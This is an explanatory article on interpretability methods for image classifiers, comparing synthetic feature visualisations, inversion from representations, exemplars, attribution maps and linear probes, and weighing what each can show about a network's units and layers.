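# Synthetic images, highlighted regions, exemplars and probe accuracy: what each shows about a neural network

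## What kinds of output do interpretability methods give?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Engineers write the training procedure but not the weights, and reading the weights one by one reveals very little. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does.

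Interpretability methods produce different kinds of output. Some generate a synthetic image, computed to activate one part of the network. Some highlight a region of a photograph. Others return a set of real photographs, and others give the percentage accuracy of a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers. Researchers developed the pictorial outputs mainly on image classifiers, so the differences are easiest to see there.

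### A small convolutional network

A hypothetical network sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, one of which is "dog". It is convolutional, meaning that each of its layers (its successive stages of computation) slides small filters across the grid of numbers from the previous stage. The first layer has 16 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the 75 numbers beneath it (25 pixels with three colour values each) by 75 weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an activation, the number that a part of the network computes for a given input.

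The filter moves two pixels at a time, so it produces a 32 by 32 grid of activations, which is one channel of the layer. The second layer applies 32 filters to the first layer's 16 grids in the same way, producing 16 by 16 grids. The third layer applies 64 filters to those, producing 8 by 8 grids. Each activation in the third layer depends on a patch of 29 by 29 pixels, which is large enough to contain a dog's face. The network then averages each of the 64 grids down to one number and computes the ten class scores as weighted sums of those averages.

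A unit is whichever component a researcher decides to study. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the whole channel, and most of its pictures are of channels. Researchers usually choose the channel averaged over its positions, because the same filter is applied everywhere in the image. The representation of a photograph in a layer is the list of all its activations in that layer. In the third layer, this list has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, or 64 if one keeps only the averages.

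A researcher can also study a weighted combination of units, called a direction, such as 0.8 times channel 12 plus 0.6 times channel 40. A single unit is the direction in which every weight but one is zero. *Feature Visualization* describes random directions as often interpretable too, though less often than single units.

Researchers study directions because many units have no single meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They looked for something subtle that cats and cars share and concluded that there was nothing. Such a unit is called polysemantic. In the same network, they found a channel that detects cars. The next layer spreads its signal over several channels that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition and guess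 that it saves units: if cars and dogs rarely appear together, the two can share units without much confusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis and cites work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for every feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the sharing. In the small network it might take the 64 averages, call them $h$, and compute from them a much longer list $z$ of, say, 512 coefficients, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds $h$ as a sum of the few directions whose coefficients are not zero. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

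$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt list, so the squared term measures the rebuilding error. The other term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer directions active but makes the rebuilt list less accurate.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test on models such as CLIP, which handle images and text together. Each unit's score is the average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by how strongly they do so. The autoencoder's units scored well above the model's own. The similarity is calculated from numerical summaries of the images rather than judged by people, so the score is only as reliable as those summaries. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the directions these autoencoders find may have no causal role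 in the model. The 512 directions are also unlabelled, so researchers still have to find out what each one responds to, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most. A sparse autoencoder therefore changes which units researchers study, but does not determine how they present what they find.

### A framework from 2023

*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) calls the form of a method's output its feedback modality, and uses it as one of six factors to sort 33 methods for convolutional networks. The other five are whether researchers add the method after training or build it into the network, whether it works class by class, whether its feedback has a meaning people can name, how much annotation it requires, and how much of the network it covers.

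The framework distinguishes two tasks that other authors treat as one. Interpreting a model means determining which features of the training data it has encoded in its internal representations. Explaining a prediction means justifying the output for a single input by the characteristics of that input the model used. For the small network, "what does the third layer encode?" is a question of interpretation, and "why did this photograph score as a dog?" is a question of explanation. The framework covers only interpretation methods.

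Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) don't follow this usage in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. They treat the two words as equivalent and instead sort methods by whether they concern one sample, a group of samples with a shared concept or class, or the whole model. The distinction matters more than the vocabulary, and it is easy to miss in a shaded photograph. The shading may show where channel 12 is active or which pixels the "dog" score is thought to depend on, and the two can look much the same.

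Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas name five kinds of visual feedback. Synthetic images are produced by optimisation or by a trained generator. Image patches are the parts of real images associated with a unit or a learned pattern, and exemplar images are whole images chosen in the same way. Averaged patches are the pixel-by-pixel mean of many patches, and heatmaps are coloured overlays that show intensity across a whole image. They note that individual patches usually show the strongest responses, whereas an average emphasises what is consistent across patches and is blurred if they have little in common.

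None of the 22 methods in their table that are applied after training gives heatmaps as feedback, although heatmaps are probably the field's best-known product. Familiar heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM's, justify single predictions, so they count as explanation, which the table leaves out. The five methods in the table that do give heatmaps all have learned prototypes built into the network, and their heatmaps show how closely each part of an image resembles a prototype.

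In the table, linear probes, the small classifiers mentioned at the start, have a dash where the kind of feedback should be. Yet the authors define modality to include "a quantitative measurement" as well as pictures, and they cite the work on linear probes as an example of such a measurement. The dash seems to follow from the list of kinds, all five of which are visual. Capsule networks, which the authors say provide no feedback on what they have learned, get the same dash, so a reader of the table alone cannot tell a method that produces a number from one that provides no feedback.

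Wan and colleagues fix this with a category for scalars, or single numbers, but they group generated images with real ones under exemplars. *Feature Visualization* gives a reason to keep the two apart, since optimisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in real photographs. It seems best to combine Wan and colleagues' category for scalars with the earlier scheme's category for synthetic images, and to group patches and heatmaps as marked regions, because both point to a place in an image. Averaged patches are closest to exemplars, because they are made from them.

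One method can give several kinds of output. TCAV tests how far a class depends on a concept. It trains a linear classifier on activations to find a direction for the concept, then measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction. It also displays the images that best match the direction. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas list TCAV under synthetic images in their table but describe its real examples in their text, while Wan and colleagues use it to illustrate scalars.

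### What goes in and what comes out

| Output | What the method requires | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image, by activation maximisation (changing an image step by step so that a unit's activation rises) | The network and a chosen unit or direction | An image that excites the unit |
| Synthetic image, by inversion (producing an image to match a given representation) | The network and the representation of one image | A reconstruction of that image |
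| Marked region, as an activation map | The network, one image and a unit | A map of where the unit is active |
| Marked region, as an attribution map | The network, one image, and the activation or prediction to account for | A map of the parts it is estimated to depend on |
| Exemplars | The network, a unit and a dataset, with no labels | The real images that activate the unit most |
| Probe accuracy | The representations of a dataset, and a label for every item | A percentage for the layer |

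Activation maximisation in its basic form needs no photographs, but some versions add a generator trained on photographs to keep the result realistic. Some inversion methods also need a dataset, because they train a second network to turn representations back into images.

An interpretability method's output is limited by its input. Exemplars come from a dataset, so they cannot show that a unit responds to fur coats if the dataset contains none. A probe can test only for a property that someone has labelled. An attribution map covers one photograph, while a probe's accuracy is measured for a layer over thousands of them.

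Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas observe that the few methods that name what they find rely on extra annotations. Network Dissection, which both surveys cover, uses outlines that people drew around objects, parts and textures in a large set of images. It compares these outlines with a channel's activation maps and gives the channel the label whose outlines overlap its maps best, so the user gets a word as well as a region. With other methods, the user looks at the picture and supplies the word, and can get it wrong.

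### A channel that responds to dogs

Suppose channel 12 in the third layer of the small network has a high average activation on most photographs of dogs and a low one on most other photographs. The channel may respond to dogs' eyes, to whole dog faces with the eyes, snout and ears in their places, or to fur in general.

Ordinary photographs of dogs hardly separate these possibilities, because they usually show eyes, face and fur together. Unusual photographs separate them by showing only some of these features. A dog seen from behind has fur but no visible eyes or face, a hairless dog has eyes and a face but no fur, and a tight close-up may show little besides an eye. A sheepskin rug should activate the channel only if it responds to fur.

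The case is invented but plausible. *Feature Visualization* discusses a channel in GoogLeNet whose synthetic image suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes, but which responded mostly to fur texture. Olah and colleagues raise the same difficulty more generally, noting that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features.

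### Four claims that an output might support

"Channel 12 is about fur" sounds like one claim. A researcher who writes it could mean any of several.

The most modest claim is that the channel's activation is higher for fur than for other content. This concerns only one unit and the inputs that excite it. Olah and colleagues count synthetic images as causal evidence for this claim, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. This evidence covers the image's effect on the unit, but not what later layers do with the unit's activation.

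A claim that information is retained is about a whole layer. If the third layer retains the position of a dog's eyes, photographs that differ in that position get different representations, so the position can in principle be recovered. This can be true even if no single channel responds most strongly to eyes. Inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's representation, gives evidence about retention because details the layer has discarded can only be filled in by guessing from general knowledge of what images look like.

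Linear readout is more demanding, because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations and compare it with a threshold. A layer can contain information that such a probe cannot recover. For example, suppose two channels are each either on or off, and the property is that exactly one of them is on. The two activations fully determine the property, but no weighted sum with a single threshold classifies all four combinations correctly. Barez and colleagues write that a successful probe shows that the property is decodable, and they class that as a correlational finding.

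Finally, the network uses the information if its output depends on it. If the weight from channel 12 to the "dog" score is zero, the channel doesn't affect that score, however strongly fur activates it. The direct test of use is an intervention, for example setting the channel to zero and measuring any change in the score.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "feature". Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a feature as a function of the input, and considers it meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that people can articulate. This criterion is close to preference. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so their definition includes use. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of channel 12 and still disagree about whether it is a fur feature.

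The four claims can also involve quite different features in the same network. Channel 12 might respond most strongly to fur, while the third layer retains the position of the eyes and a linear probe predicts the breed from that layer's activations with high accuracy. The "dog" score might depend mostly on grass, because most of the dogs in the training photographs were standing on a lawn.

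## What does an image synthesised to excite a unit show?

To find out whether channel 12 responds to fur, eyes or whole faces, a researcher can compute an image that excites the channel instead of using photographs. This method is called activation maximisation, and most researchers call the resulting images feature visualisations. *Feature Visualization* credits the idea to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to convolutional networks in 2013, and researchers still use the 2017 procedure in *Feature Visualization* as the baseline for new methods.

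### From noise to a picture

Activation maximisation changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. For the small network, the image starts as 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 random numbers. The network processes this noise as it would a photograph, which gives an average activation for channel 12. The computer then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient of that average, which is how fast it would rise with a slight increase in each of the 12,288 numbers. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, which raises the activation a little, and repeats the process with the new image, usually for several hundred rounds.

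This bare loop gives poor pictures, so researchers add a penalty on unnatural images and apply small random transformations before each measurement. The full objective is:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, $\tau$ is a random transformation such as a small shift or rotation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these transformations. $R(x)$ is the penalty, for instance on differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

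Besides a unit or a direction, $a$ can measure a whole layer or be the score of a class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the score gives better pictures than maximising the probability computed from it. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is to suppress the other classes, which doesn't improve the picture.

### Why the bare method produces noise

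Without the penalty and the transformations, the synthesised image is mostly fine-grained noise, although the unit responds to it strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these images to adversarial examples, images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

Researchers don't fully understand why the noise forms, but the spacing of the filters partly explains it. The small network's first-layer filters move two pixels at a time, so each pixel away from the edges lies under nine, six or four positions of a filter. Each position adds a term to the pixel's gradient, so pixels under more positions tend to have larger gradients. These differences form a regular checkerboard, which builds up in the image over hundreds of steps.

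Training probably matters too. It uses only photographs, so it does not discourage units from responding strongly to patterns that no photograph contains. An optimisation that can set every pixel freely often produces such a pattern.

### What each regulariser assumes

A regulariser is anything that steers the optimisation towards natural-looking images. Each one works by building in an assumption about natural images, and that assumption affects the resulting image.

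The simplest regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at every step. Both assume that photographs are smooth, so they suppress edges and fine detail as well as noise. If channel 12 responds to individual hairs, a strong smoothness penalty could remove the texture that excites it and leave something else, such as the rounded outline of a head.

Researchers who apply random shifts, rotations and changes of scale assume that whatever the unit detects will survive small movements. These transformations remove noise that depends on exact pixel positions, but they would also weaken a real preference for one exact angle. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and larger transformations. The 2017 recipe used at least a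 dozen, and they find that no number is enough for recent networks.

*Feature Visualization* also uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The optimisation adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that the fine ones don't dominate. This affects which of many peaks in the unit's activation the search reaches, and therefore the final picture, without changing the objective or which images excite the unit most.

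A generator trained on photographs imposes the strongest assumptions, because the optimisation searches only among images the generator can make. The results look the most like photographs, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can tell what comes from the network under study and what comes from the generator. For example, a generator trained mostly on photographs of dogs facing the camera might draw eyes next to any patch of fur.

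### Asking for several pictures

A unit can respond to several kinds of content, but one run produces only one image. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together, with an extra term that penalises similarity between them. The term measures similarity by comparing tables, one for each image, of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds in the same places.

A varied set of synthesised images led the researchers to correct their first reading of a GoogLeNet channel that had seemed to detect dog heads. The original single image had eyes and only downward-curving edges, but some images in the set had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Photographs broadly confirmed that the channel responds to fur, though one that excited it showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur. A channel in a later layer turned out to respond to several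 kinds of ball.

However, pushing the pictures to differ can introduce content that has nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of eyes. A pair of eyes in one of channel 12's pictures could therefore be there because eyes excite the channel or because of the diversity term.

### The case for synthesis

If most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the photographs that excite channel 12 will show both dogs and grass, and we can't tell from them which of the two matters. Activation maximisation puts grass in the picture only if grass raises the activation or a regulariser favours it. The main argument for the method is that it can separate what excites a unit from what usually appears alongside it.

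Photographs can still correct an interpretation, as the spoon did, but an optimised image can show content that the dataset lacks, such as fur without eyes. A researcher can also optimise two units at once to see how they combine, or ask how an image would have to change for another unit to respond.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that units can respond to background that regularly accompanied their usual content in training, and that activation maximisation does nothing to keep such background out of the image. If training left channel 12 with a slight response to grass, grass may appear in the picture. The grass does raise the channel's activation, but a viewer can't tell from the picture whether it contributes a lot or a little.

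The argument is also strongest for weakly regularised images, which people find hardest to interpret. A generator makes the images clearer by adding correlations from its training photographs, which brings back the problem that synthesis was supposed to avoid.

### Do photographs excite the unit in the same way?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an alteration to Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, that changed the visualisation of every unit in the network's last layer. The network's accuracy on test photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

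Few networks come from someone who wants to mislead, so the more important test used an ordinary Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a visualisation of "cat" can hardly explain how the network processes cats unless it excites roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They tested this on units in the last layer, because each corresponds to one known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 recipe, and compared the activations these produced in each layer with those produced by photographs. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. They rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

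The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was no more like photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baselines with two other collections of photographs after a reviewer asked whether any unusual image would do as badly as the visualisations. One collection contained none of the classes the network had learned. Through most of the network, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than visualisations were to ordinary photographs. This degree of unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though Geirhos and colleagues allow that visualisations may be far stranger than anything in either collection.

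The earlier claim about preference still holds in part, because the synthetic image does excite the unit, as anyone can confirm by running the network on it. But the result casts doubt on using the image to infer what the unit responds to in photographs. A visualisation may raise the "cat" score through channels that photographs of cats barely activate, and in that case its shapes are a poor guide to what the network responds to in a real cat.

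The test also has limits. The correlation covers all the activations in a layer, including many that have little effect on the class score, so it measures only indirectly how the network computes that score. The test covers only class units in one fairly old network and pictures made by one method. The result might differ for a channel in a middle layer, which has fewer layers beneath it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may behave differently. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and running the similarity check on every new method.

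### What a peak reveals about other values

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues hoped that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly would be a reasonable first approximation to what the unit does. A small example illustrates a mathematical objection to this.

Let $x$ be the amount of fur in an image, from 0 for no fur to 1 for an image full of it. Suppose one unit's activation is $x^{10}$ and another's is $x^{0.1}$. Both activations increase from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, so a perfect visualisation would show the same image for each unit. At $x=0.5$, though, the first unit's activation is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.93. The first hardly responds until fur fills nearly the whole image, while the second responds almost fully to a small patch. A prediction for $x=0.5$ based only on the peak would be the same for both units, so it must be wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them.

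Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the user has more than a real visualisation provides, namely the exact images at which a function $f$ is lowest and highest, and its values there. Call this information $\Phi(f)$, and let $D$ be any rule that turns it into a prediction for every image. One such rule always predicts the midpoint of the range, and it is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can promise better. For every rule $D$ and every $f$, there is another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

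$$\|f'-D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty\ge\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the prediction's largest error on any image. The proof uses two functions. One stays at the minimum until halfway to the peak and then climbs, while the other reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

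This holds even if the user knows that $f$ is a trained neural network, or that it never decreases. The user can't reliably tell even whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Prediction is reliable only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

However, the theorem's standard is very demanding. A rule fails if any function defeats it, and its error is measured at the single worst image. A researcher who studies channel 12 would be satisfied with correct predictions about that one trained unit for most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their analysis is worst-case, but argue that simple functions are enough to defeat any rule, so the counterexamples can't be dismissed as contrived. The example above supports them, since $x^{10}$ and $x^{0.1}$ average about 0.09 and 0.91 over the interval and differ widely across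 most of it. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained units behave like this.

They also state that similar results hold for average error, up to constants that depend on the number of input dimensions. They don't work out the constants, and an image has many thousands of dimensions, so the theorem may still allow predictions that are good on average. People do beat chance when they predict some units' responses from synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading a picture may happen to suit a particular unit, although a viewer can't tell from the picture whether it does.

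I would put the weight of the theorem on that last point.

Visualisations can still be useful, but how useful depends on how trained units tend to behave, and a picture of the peak is no evidence about that. This evidence is easy to collect by running the network on images with half as much fur and recording the activation.

Simpler units may be easier to interpret, though the evidence is preliminary. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient changed direction in the first steps of the optimisation. People had found the units with steadier gradients easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and the interpretability score). A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no such relation.

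### Methods since 2023

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint. They noticed that visualisations of a recent network contained far more fine-grained wave patterns than photographs do, which they had not seen in older networks. In a Fourier transform, each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude $r$ at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

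$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The choice is based on experiments in which human recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. MACO needs no $\lambda$ and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. It still assumes that every image has the average photograph's mixture of broad and fine patterns, so it can't produce an image packed with fine hair, even if that is what channel 12 responds to best.

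Fel and colleagues score MACO partly on plausibility, meaning how close a visualisation of a class is to real images of that class. This score doesn't measure whether each layer processes the visualisation as it would a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues checked that only for the 2017 recipe, so we can't infer from their result whether MACO would pass or fail the same check.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit. It maximises

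$$a(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x))-f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|$$

where $f_\ell$ gives the activations of a chosen layer. The penalty keeps the new image close to the original as that layer represents it. With $\lambda$ at zero, the image drifts far from the photograph, and with a very large $\lambda$ it barely changes. Early layers worked best for the penalty.

This method did go through the similarity check, and its accentuated images were, on average, closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. This is partly because the method starts from a photograph and penalises departures from the photograph's activations. The result also varied with $\lambda$, with strong penalties giving high similarity in early layers but lower similarity in late ones.

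A viewer can still misread an image that the network processes naturally. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image took on features of a bus, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that class. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore add an attribution map, which hides changes in regions that didn't contribute to the original activation.

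They also tested whether accentuated images help people predict which of two similar photographs will excite a unit. Accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photographs that most excite the unit and 50.3% with no explanation. They report a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors in their table are about five percentage points each. Differences this small would not normally be significant with errors that large, so the result needs replication.

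VITAL gives up maximisation altogether. Görgün and colleagues take a set of reference images, such as 50 photographs of a class, and adjust the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For each channel, they sort the activations at all positions by size and compare them with the sorted activations of the references, averaged over the set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)}-\bar z'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

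Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation for the synthetic image and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ is the corresponding average for the references. The optimisation minimises this quantity in several layers at once. An image with twenty dog faces would have too many high activations in the channels that respond to faces, so the method discourages the repeated patterns that are common in older visualisations. For units inside the network, the references are image patches that excite the unit strongly. To keep out background such as grass, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

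Görgün and colleagues visualised the classes of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and had both ResNet-50 and the separately trained CLIP classify the resulting images. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses statistics of real activations.

| Images | ResNet-50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | All, by selection | 69.1% |
| 2017 recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% |
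| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

ResNet-50's classification of VITAL's images is weak evidence for the method, because VITAL synthesises them to match ResNet-50's activations on real members of the class. CLIP's classification is more independent, but it measures whether the class is recognisable, not whether the image reflects what ResNet-50 computes.

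A study with 58 participants has a similar difficulty. Participants rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods, and their own descriptions of its class images came closer to the correct label. For units inside the network, though, they rated how well each image matched the crops that excite the unit most, and VITAL builds its images to resemble such crops. Participants did not have to predict how a unit would respond to a new image.

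The supplement to *VITAL* compares how strongly synthetic images and photographs excite 90 units inside ResNet-50. A score of 0.5 means that the synthetic images excite a unit about as strongly as the 50 photographs that excite it most. VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 recipe 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The two low scores are odd for methods that maximise activation, and they conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that visualisations usually excite units much more than photographs do, including in ResNet-50. Differences in settings may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the comparison is a poor guide to how well the older methods can perform.

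Görgün and colleagues don't cite the similarity check or include it in their main benchmarks. VITAL would probably score well on it because the method already pushes activations towards those of photographs, but a good score would mean less for the same reason. The method also depends on its reference images. When the researchers corrupted more and more of them, CLIP's accuracy fell as low as 47.3%, while ResNet-50's stayed above 99.8%. A picture built from photographs of dogs on lawns can also include the lawns, except where the relevance weights remove them.

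Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, could make synthetic images look like photographs. Görgün and colleagues consider these models promising but warn that they could add their own artefacts and make the images less faithful to the network under study. Realistic artefacts would be harder to notice than noise, and the similarity check might not detect them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs show cows only on grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass the check, even though the cows have no effect on the unit.

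## What does an image reconstructed from a representation show?

Inversion starts from a photograph, whereas activation maximisation starts from a unit. A researcher runs the network on the photograph, records the representation in one layer, and tries to rebuild the photograph from that representation alone. The result is evidence about what the layer as a whole retains, regardless of what its individual channels respond to most strongly.

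### Matching the representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, use the same step-by-step optimisation from random noise, but aim for a representation close to the photograph's. If $x_0$ is the photograph and $\Phi(x)$ is the representation of an image $x$, they look for

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

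The fraction measures how far apart the two representations are, relative to the size of the target. $R(x)$ is again a penalty on unnatural images, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

The penalty matters because many images share one representation. The small network's third layer reduces 12,288 pixel values to 4,096 activations, and any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same list. The network also loses information when it replaces negative totals with zero, because totals of −1 and −5 both become zero. Keeping only the 64 averages discards most information about position as well. Moving the dog eight pixels to the left shifts each third-layer grid by one position, which leaves its average unchanged except for effects at the edges. An image reconstructed from the averages could therefore show the dog almost anywhere.

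### Averaging the possible images

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a second network, called a decoder, to turn representations back into images. They show it many photographs with their representations and adjust its weights to reduce the average squared error in the pixels:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(\Phi(x))\|^2$$

The function $f$ that minimises this error returns $\mathbb{E}[x\mid\Phi(x)=\phi_0]$, the average of all natural images whose representation is $\phi_0$, weighted by how common each one is.

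Suppose two equally common photographs have the same representation and are identical except that the dog's collar is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. A decoder that always draws a black collar has an average squared error of 0.5 per collar pixel, while one that always draws a grey collar has an error of 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, although neither collar is grey. Blur in the decoder's image has the same cause, and it indicates which details the representation does not determine.

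Mahendran and Vedaldi's method would instead give one possible image per run, perhaps with a black collar the first time and a white one the next. In a later paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), they argue that separate samples may be more useful than an average for studying which image details a representation leaves undetermined. However, the trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while the optimisation takes about 6 seconds.

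### What survives in each layer of AlexNet

Both pairs of researchers studied AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. In a fully connected layer, every activation depends on the whole previous layer. The last layer, fc8, has 1,000 activations, one score for each class.

The percentages below, from the 2014 paper, are the distance remaining between the two representations as a share of the average distance between representations of different photographs.

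| Layer | Remaining distance | Image from matching | Image from the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Almost the original photograph | Very close to the photograph |
| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | Faithful but fuzzy | Similar, without fine detail |
| First fully connected (fc6) | 18.6% | Parts like those in the original, rearranged | Much blurrier, with colours and rough positions preserved |
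| Last (fc8) | 8.5% | Some recognisable parts | Blurry, with colours and rough positions preserved |

The last layer has the smallest remaining distance but one of the least faithful images. A small distance means that the optimisation matched the representation, but the image may still look unlike the photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead measured pixel error, which roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and fc6.

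Dosovitskiy and Brox observe that the matched images from the higher layers are sharper than their own but lose the original colours and positions, which their decoder recovers. The most likely explanation is that colour has only a small effect on these representations. An image in the wrong colour could then still match the representation closely, whereas a decoder trained to reduce pixel error is likely to learn to use even a weak trace of colour. If so, a detail missing from a matched image may still be present in the layer.

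The fc8 scores only need to identify the class, but they also retain information about the individual photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, and ran the decoder on the fc8 scores of each. The decoder recovered the colours precisely. They then repeated the reconstruction with only the five highest scores, and again with those five set to zero. The quality depended mostly on the many low scores for classes the network had not predicted. This makes some sense, because a green apple and a red one probably resemble different incorrect classes.

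To estimate how much information AlexNet loses because of its training, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights together with the decoder's to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the higher layers improved greatly, so the size of these layers explains only part of the blur. Training for classification accounts for much of the rest.

### Details that the layer did not supply

A decoder learns what photographs usually look like, so it can fill in details that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this with HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in an image. They computed HOG from greyscale images, so it contained no colour, but their decoder still produced colour pictures. It often coloured the sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but left some other areas grey and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

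Someone who saw only the successful reconstructions might wrongly conclude that HOG retains colour. The apple experiment is better evidence that AlexNet does, because the researchers changed the apple's colour. A decoder that relied on the usual colours of apples would be unlikely to produce a blue one. The same check would work for other details. If a reconstruction from the small network's third layer shows a dog's eyes, a researcher can move the eyes in the photograph and see whether they move in the reconstruction.

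Matching has a similar weakness, though its penalty adds smoothness rather than grass or sky. When Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered the penalty considerably, the optimisation still matched AlexNet's representations very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. In a small study for the 2016 paper, 13 people compared reconstructions made with different penalties. They found the images easier to interpret with at least some penalty, and preferred a strong penalty for the deepest layers. A readable image from such a layer is therefore one of many that match, and which one the optimisation produces depends largely on the penalty.

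### Several reconstructions of one photograph

Running the optimisation from several noise images gives several reconstructions. Their differences indicate what the layer discards, unless the optimisation simply failed in a different way each time. To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the method from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. Except with the strongest penalty, the reconstructions of a photograph matched its representation about equally well, so failed runs probably don't explain the differences. In most cases, with a suitable penalty, AlexNet also gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original.

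Their examples come from VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier than AlexNet. In reconstructions of a spoonbill, a wading bird, from one of the last convolutional layers, the legs were in different positions. Reconstructions from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. Reconstructions of an abstract painting from the later convolutional layers kept the general texture, but the corners, edges and coloured patches were in different places each time.

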